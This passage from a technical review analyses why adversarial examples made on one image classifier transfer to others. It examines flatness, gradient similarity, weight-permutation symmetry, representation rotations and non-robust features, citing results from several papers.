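SAM with a large ρ nearly triples transfer on ImageNet, but takes twice as much computation to train. The gain doesn't come from a more accurate classifier, since a ResNet-18 on ImageNet reached 67.89 per cent accuracy with the large ρ, compared with 69.84 with ordinary training and 70.29 with the usual ρ. Stronger weight decay, which also restrains the weights by pulling them all towards zero, made transfer worse.

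These are the best results in favour of flatness, and they make it more puzzling that flatness fails in single LGV networks. One difference is that SAM optimises for flatness and low loss together throughout training, while LGV's extra epochs lose some accuracy in reaching a flat region and never converge there.

Adding SAM to LGV improves transfer only slightly. Starting LGV from the SAM network instead of the ordinary one raised transfer on ImageNet from 53.5 to 54.7 per cent. The same change raised transfer from 47.0 to 72.5 per cent with random resizing and from 27.8 to 52.8 per cent with Ghost Networks. *Going Further* presents SAM and LGV as complementary, but a gain of 1.2 points is more consistent with the two mostly providing the same benefit.

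Another possibility is that LGV's high learning rate undoes the benefit of SAM training. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence of this on CIFAR-10. Averaged over four targets, attacks from a SAM surrogate transferred 76.0 per cent of the time. After LGV's extra epochs with ordinary training, the resulting set of networks reached only 70.4 per cent, but with SAM in the extra epochs too, it reached 80.6. An ordinary network given extra epochs with SAM reached 79.6, almost as high, so the region where the networks end up matters more than where they start. Sampling a wide region is not enough to help, since the set trained without SAM in the extra epochs did worse than the single network it started from.

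### Smoothness and gradient similarity

Zhang and colleagues argue that transfer depends on gradient similarity as well as flatness. They consider flatness in the pixels rather than the weights, and call a surrogate smooth if the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of its loss with respect to the pixels is small on average. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's input gradient and the target's. If the loss is smooth, the gradient at the clean image stays valid over the whole perturbation, but this is useful only if the gradient points in a direction that also harms the target.

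They adapt a theorem that puts a lower limit on the probability of transfer, and the limit rises with both quantities. Similarity enters through the term

$$-\frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon - c}\sqrt{2 - 2S},$$

where $S$ is the lowest cosine over all images, $1-\alpha$ is the success rate on the surrogate, and $c$ depends on the target and is small by their estimate. For two ordinary networks they measured an average cosine of 0.141. Even with that value the term is about −1.3, which is larger in size than any probability, so the limit is probably below zero and guarantees nothing. The theorem is useful mainly for picking out what to measure.

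Their measurements are more convincing. The next table is for a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG-16 target on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255.

| Training of the surrogate | Loss in the pixels | Cosine with target | Transfer rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0.141 | 42.3 |
| Softened labels | smoother | 0.047 | 28.6 |
| Penalty on the pixel gradient of the loss | much smoother | 0.139 | 55.6 |
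| Penalty on the pixel gradients of the scores | much smoother | 0.185 | 65.8 |
| SAM | somewhat smoother | 0.196 | 64.3 |

Softened labels, which train the network to be less certain, make the loss smoother but reduce transfer, because the surrogate's gradients no longer align with the target's. Penalizing the loss gradient leaves the cosine similarity between the two almost unchanged and raises transfer by 13 points, so smoothness helps when similarity stays the same. SAM transfers better than that penalty although its loss is less smooth. It also raises similarity, which suggests a second explanation for its success in *Going Further*. Training for flat weights may help partly because it brings the surrogate's gradients closer to those of other networks.

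The ranking of the methods depends on the dataset. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, SAM transferred worse than the penalty on the scores in all 24 comparisons. In adversarial training, as the training perturbations grow, the surrogate keeps getting smoother and its gradients keep getting less similar to those of other networks, while transfer first rises and then falls.

Across all the surrogates, similarity correlated more strongly with transfer than smoothness did in 22 of 24 combinations of target and budget. On ImageNette, the correlations were 0.72 to 0.86 for similarity and 0.41 to 0.63 for smoothness. On CIFAR-10, the gap narrowed as the budget grew, and at 16/255 smoothness overtook similarity for two of the four targets. This makes sense because curvature matters more over a longer distance. An attacker can measure smoothness on the surrogate but cannot measure similarity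 to an unknown target, which may be one reason researchers have concentrated on flatness.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, which introduced the PGN attack, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) both report that flatter adversarial examples transfer better, but acknowledge that a theoretical link was missing. In *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2023) derived a bound on transfer and concluded that it challenges the belief that flatness improves transfer. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives another bound, which depends on both flatness and the discrepancy between the surrogate and target models. Like Zhang and colleagues, it treats flatness as one condition among several.

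Flatness helps the attacker only if the loss is also high. Gubri and colleagues point out that the flattest possible loss is a constant one, which gives the attacker no gradient. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) makes the same point about the finished image, where a broad plateau doesn't help if the loss there is too low to fool the target. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) still starts from the older view that examples at flat maxima tend to transfer better.

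### Tuning the weights during the attack

Adversarial Weight Tuning, the attack of Chen and colleagues, aims for flatness in both the weights and the pixels and needs no training data. Before each attack step, the attacker uses a SAM-style update to adjust the surrogate's weights, lowering its loss on the clean image and the current adversarial example. This is in effect a little adversarial training on a single image. The attack step then raises the loss on the adjusted network, using gradients from 20 random points around the image, as PGN does. Afterwards the attacker restores the original weights.

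PGN is close to this attack without the tuning, so comparing the two estimates what the tuning adds. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255, average transfer to nine transformers rose from 52.9 per cent with PGN to 61.7 per cent with the tuned attack, and average transfer to four convolutional networks rose from 77.8 to 81.9 per cent. With a ResNet-101 surrogate, the gains were about half as large on the transformers (4.6 points) and only 1.4 points on the convolutional networks. The tuning adds two gradient computations to the 40 already in each step, so extra computation explains little of the gains.

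The weight changes are directed, and they also make the surrogate a slightly different network at every step. The gain could come from flatness, from the variety of networks or from the resemblance to adversarial training. Replacing each tuning update with a random weight change of the same length would show whether the direction matters.

Chen and colleagues also propose scoring an adversarial example by adding Gaussian noise to the surrogate's weights and measuring how much the surrogate's output on the example changes. A small change means the example is stable in random weight directions, and they expect such examples to transfer better. Among 100 examples made on a ResNet-50, the score had a correlation of −0.64 with the effect on a VGG-16, as they predicted.

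The score is much less reliable for comparing different attacks. With noise of 0.01 on the ResNet-50, examples made with plain momentum score 1.75 and PGN examples score 1.98, so the momentum examples are more stable. Yet the momentum examples fool ViT-B/16 11.7 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent for PGN. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of noise samples, ten for each score. That may be part of the reason, but PGN also looks less stable than momentum at noise levels of 0.001 and 0.1. An example can evidently be fairly sensitive to random changes in the surrogate's weights and still transfer well to networks that differ from the surrogate in other ways.

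## Whether transfer comes from shared weights, shared representations or shared behaviour

RD adds noise around a single set of weights, yet the resulting images also transfer better to networks that other people trained from different random starts. Gubri and colleagues acknowledge that the reason is not obvious, since the surrogate and target sit in different minima of the training loss. One possible explanation is that the target is roughly a noisy copy of the surrogate, so an image that still fools the surrogate under noise also fools the target. The Bayesian attack similarly treats the surrogate and target as draws from one distribution.

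### The distance to a separately trained network

RD's noise of 0.005 per weight puts every noisy copy about 25 units from the surrogate. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) measured the distance between two ResNet-50s trained on the same images from different random starting weights. It was 255 units for chest X-rays and between 777 and 822 for three sets of photographs and drawings. If Gubri and colleagues' networks are similarly far apart, the target is 10 to 33 times as far from the surrogate as the noisy copies are.

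The comparison is rough, partly because Neyshabur and colleagues' networks had no batch normalisation and were not trained on ImageNet. The figures for how far fine-tuning moves a network also differ by a factor of 20 or more between two tables in their paper, although the larger figures would suggest even greater distances. *Learning Neural Network Subspaces* (2021) points out that distances between networks with batch normalisation also depend partly on the arbitrary scale of their weights.

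The surrogate's own loss is a more reliable guide. At 100 units in a random direction, it is close to the loss from guessing, so isotropic noise ruins the network well before it could cover a gap of several hundred units. The noise is also not directed towards the target. It typically moves the weights 0.005 units along the line from surrogate to target, the same as along any other single direction. Nearly all the movement is perpendicular to that line, so the noisy copies end up slightly further from the target than the surrogate. If the surrogate is 255 units away, a typical noisy copy is 256 units away.

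Neyshabur and colleagues also tested networks whose weights lie on the straight line between those of two trained networks. Accuracy dropped along the line when the two had been trained separately, even from the same random weights, but not when both had been fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. Adding noise to the surrogate's weights therefore samples one region of low loss, while a separately trained target usually sits in another. This means the idea that the target is a noisy copy of the surrogate is not literally true.

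### The same function with different weights

A large distance between weights need not mean that two networks behave differently. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) notes that the two have no necessary relationship, and reordering a network's hidden units gives an extreme case. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write out the argument. Let $W_1$ and $b_1$ be the weights and biases of a hidden layer, $W_2$ the weights of the next layer, and $P$ a matrix that reorders the hidden units. The changes

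$$W_1' = PW_1, \qquad b_1' = Pb_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2P^{\top}$$

leave the output the same for every input, because the next layer undoes the reordering. A ResNet-50 has about $10^{55{,}109}$ such reorderings.

In the two-pixel linear network with $W = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}$ and $v = (1, 1)$, swapping the hidden units exchanges the rows of $W$ and leaves $v$ unchanged. This moves the weights 4.2 units, although they were only 3.3 units from zero to begin with. The input gradient is still $(3,\, 0.1)$, so every adversarial image made on either the original or the swapped network works equally well on the other.

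Isotropic weight noise has the same effect on the original and reordered networks, because reordering independent Gaussian values with equal variances does not change their joint distribution. Noisy copies of the two networks therefore compute the same distribution of functions, and RD would produce the same distribution of images from either. For this kind of noise, the surrogate's position in weight space matters only through the functions that nearby weights compute.

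Shared weights could still explain transfer if reordering the units of a separately trained target brought its weights close to the surrogate's. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) reports that an existing matching method recovered the original order without error in shuffled copies of VGG11 and ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, where order was the only difference.

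Separately trained networks are harder to match. Ainsworth and colleagues removed the rise in loss between two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 by reordering the neurons in one of them, but on ImageNet they only reduced it. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) finds that such matching mainly aligns the directions that each layer amplifies most and cannot bring the distance between the two networks' weights to zero. Two networks of the same design may therefore share a region of low loss after reordering, but nothing suggests that their weights come within a distance of 25 of each other.

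### Targets with another architecture

Even this weaker idea fails for a target such as VGG19. Its weights do not correspond one to one with those of a ResNet-50, so no reordering can match them and the distance between them is undefined.

A common architecture may add to RD's benefit, but it can hardly be the main reason RD works. If RD worked by imitating the target's weights, it should help most against ResNet-50, the only one of the eight targets with the surrogate's architecture. Under the L-infinity budget, RD raises the transfer rate to ResNet-50 by a relative 34 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for VGG19 and 31 per cent for DenseNet-201. Under L2, the rate for ResNet-50 rises by 38 per cent, the smallest relative gain of the eight. ResNet-50 does gain the most in percentage points, and a rate that starts at 54 per cent cannot rise by as large a proportion as one that starts at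 8 per cent.

The target could still be close to the surrogate in behaviour. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) tracked three small convolutional networks trained from different random starts on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their weights started far apart and moved further apart, but their outputs started almost the same, changed in similar ways for most of training and separated only late on.

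Neyshabur and colleagues' results on clip art also suggest that separately trained networks behave similarly. Two ResNet-50s trained from scratch each misclassified about 42 per cent of the test images, and roughly 87 per cent of each network's errors were shared with the other. If the errors were independent, only about 42 per cent would have been shared. Some of the overlap must come from images that are hard for any network.

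Similar answers on ordinary images are not enough for transfer, because the networks can still respond differently to small changes in the pixels. Shared behaviour could still explain transfer if the noisy copies respond to these changes differently from the surrogate, and some of these differences resemble those between the surrogate and other networks. This explanation applies to any architecture, but it is a hypothesis about input gradients, and the distances between weights neither support nor refute it.

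### Rotating a representation

Networks might instead share what their inner layers compute. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show with a simple model that transfer does not require inner layers to use the same coordinates. A network turns the image into $H$ numbers, $\varphi(x)$, and computes its score as $w \cdot \varphi(x)$. A second network uses

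$$\tilde{\varphi}(x) = Q^{-1}\varphi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{\top}w,$$

where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. The two changes cancel, so both networks give every image the same score. Any change to the pixels therefore has the same effect on both, and pixel attacks transfer perfectly.

Now suppose the attacker can write directly into the representation. The most effective change δ of a given length points along $w$. If the attacker adds the same list of numbers to the second network's representation, its score changes by $w \cdot Q\delta$, and the share of the effect that remains is

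$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

$R$ is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy. For a random $Q$, it is negative half the time, so the attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The average size of $R$ is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, or 0.035 for $H = 512$. The probability that the effect on the second network is even a fifth as large as on the first, in either direction, is less than 1 in 13,000.

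The probability of a large effect falls exponentially with the layer's width $H$, but the average size of the effect falls only as $1/\sqrt{H}$, so a layer four times as wide still passes on half as much. Gupta and colleagues' summary that harm falls exponentially with $H$ is therefore true only of the probability of a large effect.

A random rotation is also more drastic than the reorderings that a ReLU layer allows. If $Q$ only reorders the units at random, the attack keeps an average share $m^2/q$ of its effect, where $m$ is the mean of the entries of $w$ and $q$ is the mean of their squares. For $w = (1, 3)$ this share is 0.8. It is zero only if the entries average to zero, so an attack could transfer much better than the model predicts between two networks that differ only in the order of their units.

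### Attacks on the inner layers of ten networks

Gupta and colleagues then tested the idea on ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, which differed only in random seed and reached about 95 per cent accuracy. They took 20 images of one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make the surrogate assign them all to another chosen class. In one version they added the perturbation to the pixels. In the others they added it to an inner layer's output, then applied the same values at the same layer of the remaining networks.

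The pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other networks as on the surrogate, or slightly less well. The inner-layer perturbations succeeded on the surrogate but mostly failed elsewhere. Making them larger did not help, nor did making them on as many as seven networks at once. The model predicts this, since the coordinates of seven networks hold no information about those of an eighth.

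Perturbations at layer 1 sometimes partly transferred. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because the networks' representations have diverged less at that layer than at later ones. That seems plausible, because layer 1 is close to the pixels, which all the networks share.

The pixel results may overstate how well pixel attacks transfer. The smallest limit on the change to any single value was 0.25. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that is almost 64/255, or 16 times the limit Gubri and colleagues used. The group also used the same limits at every layer, although activations differ in scale. The contrast between pixels and inner layers is still strong evidence, because the inner-layer attacks worked on the networks they were made for.

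### Why activation noise is a different operation

These failures are not clear evidence against activation noise, because the two methods use the inner layer differently. In Gupta and colleagues' attack, the inner-layer perturbation is the attack itself, so the attacker has to insert it into the target. FAUG adds noise only in the surrogate, and the target receives only an image.

The rotation model makes the difference exact. Let $a(x)$ be the surrogate's inner representation and $b$ the rest of the network, which need not be linear. The rotated network has the representation $Q^{-1}a(x)$, and the rest of it computes $\tilde{b}(z) = b(Qz)$. With activation noise $e$, its output is

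$$\tilde{b}\left(Q^{-1}a(x) + e\right) = b\left(a(x) + Qe\right).$$

Rotating isotropic Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution, so $Qe$ has the same distribution as $e$. An attacker using activation noise would therefore produce the same distribution of images from either network, even though the rotation ruins an attack inserted into the representation.

The same distinction explains why attacks with a learned guide can transfer so well. They change pixels, and the target then computes its own activations from the image.

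A rotation changes a representation's coordinates but not the information in it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation. Neyshabur and colleagues compared layers using centred kernel alignment, an index that ignores rotations and runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical up to rotation and scale). For the two clip-art networks that made so many of the same mistakes, the index was below 0.01 at every layer they reported. The way they computed the index may partly explain such low values, but the results still suggest that two networks can behave alike with little similarity between their internal representations.

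### Shared fragile patterns

If neither weights nor representations need to match, the networks must respond to pixels in some similar way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes this similarity to the training data. Images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns fools all of the networks.

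Ilyas and colleagues call such a pattern a useful, non-robust feature, where a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, and $f$ scaled to have mean zero, the pattern is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robust if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\right]$$

is positive too, where δ ranges over the changes the attacker may make.

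A faint texture might raise 10,000 pixel values by 1/255 in pictures of dogs and lower them by 1/255 in pictures of cats. If the rest of the picture makes each value vary independently by about 20/255, a single pixel is almost useless for telling the two animals apart. But the average of all 10,000 varies by only 0.2/255, a fifth of the shift the texture causes, so the texture identifies the animal almost perfectly. An attacker who can change each value by up to 4/255 can easily reverse the texture without anyone noticing. Any network that learns to use the texture is vulnerable to the same change, whatever its weights or inner representations.

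To test whether adversarial perturbations contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set of perturbed images. They changed each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a wrong class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the whole set looks mislabelled. They trained new networks on this set and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

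| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, wrong class fixed by the true class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the most convincing evidence. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", for example, a network that learned what dogs look like to people would call ordinary dogs cats. The networks did better than the 10 per cent that guessing gives on CIFAR-10, so they must have learned to classify from the perturbations. The random version is a slightly weaker test. Ilyas and colleagues report that Goh found a small part of its accuracy can come from robust patterns that the perturbations strengthened.

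Ilyas and colleagues tested transfer by training five architectures on the version with fixed wrong classes, using perturbations made on a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned best from these perturbations were also the ones that ordinary ResNet-50 adversarial examples fooled most often. Five architectures are a small sample, and one that resembles a ResNet-50 might do well on both measures for other reasons. They also cite a result by Nakkiran that supports this link. He deliberately constructed adversarial perturbations that did not transfer, and training on them did not produce a good classifier. His result also means that some adversarial examples exploit weaknesses specific to one network.

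Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos proved, according to Gubri and colleagues, that linear classifiers trained on independent samples of the same data share adversarial directions with high probability. But a linear classifier's input gradient is its weight vector, so the result cannot show whether transfer comes from shared weights or shared behaviour.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues instead that networks share robust patterns more than fragile ones. It reports that adversarial examples made on a robust surrogate transfer better than those made on an ordinary one, until the surrogate becomes too robust. The benefit of slight adversarial training in *Going Further* fits this account well. Both accounts trace transfer to patterns in the data, and they are compatible if the most fragile patterns vary most between networks and light adversarial training removes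 those first.

### What shared patterns predict for noise

Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.141 between the input gradients of two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a part that comes from shared patterns and a private part, and that the private parts are at right angles to each other and to the shared part. If the two gradients are equally long, the shared part accounts for 14 per cent of their squared length. Halving the length of the surrogate's private part would raise the cosine to 0.24. Removing that part would raise the cosine only to 0.38, because the target would still have its own private part.

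Noise would help if averaging over it shrank the private part more than the shared part, which is plausible. RD hardly affects accuracy, so the patterns that accuracy depends on must mostly survive its noise. Training does nothing to preserve a sensitivity that contributes nothing to accuracy, and it may well differ between noisy copies. This is only an argument, and it does not cover feature mixing, which cuts the surrogate's accuracy on clean images to about half and still produces strong targeted attacks.

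On this account, weight noise and activation noise should both work, since both change how the network responds to the image, and neither has a built-in advantage. Gradient noise should fail because it averages to zero and does not shrink the private part. Relative gains should also be similar for targets of different architectures, as they are for RD. Unlike the misalignment hypothesis, the account does not require the target's loss to be a shifted copy of the surrogate's. It explains less about learned directions, and it does not explain why LGV's directions still beat isotropic noise after Gubri and colleagues transplanted them to another network.

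Ilyas and colleagues' experiment could be adapted to test whether noise favours shared patterns. A researcher would build the mislabelled training set once with plain I-FGSM and once with weight or activation noise, keep only images that fool the surrogate equally strongly, and train new networks on each set. If noise does favour shared patterns, the networks trained on the second set should classify ordinary images better. If they did no better, even though the second set's images transferred more often, noise would have to help transfer in some other way, perhaps by finding places where the loss is flatter.
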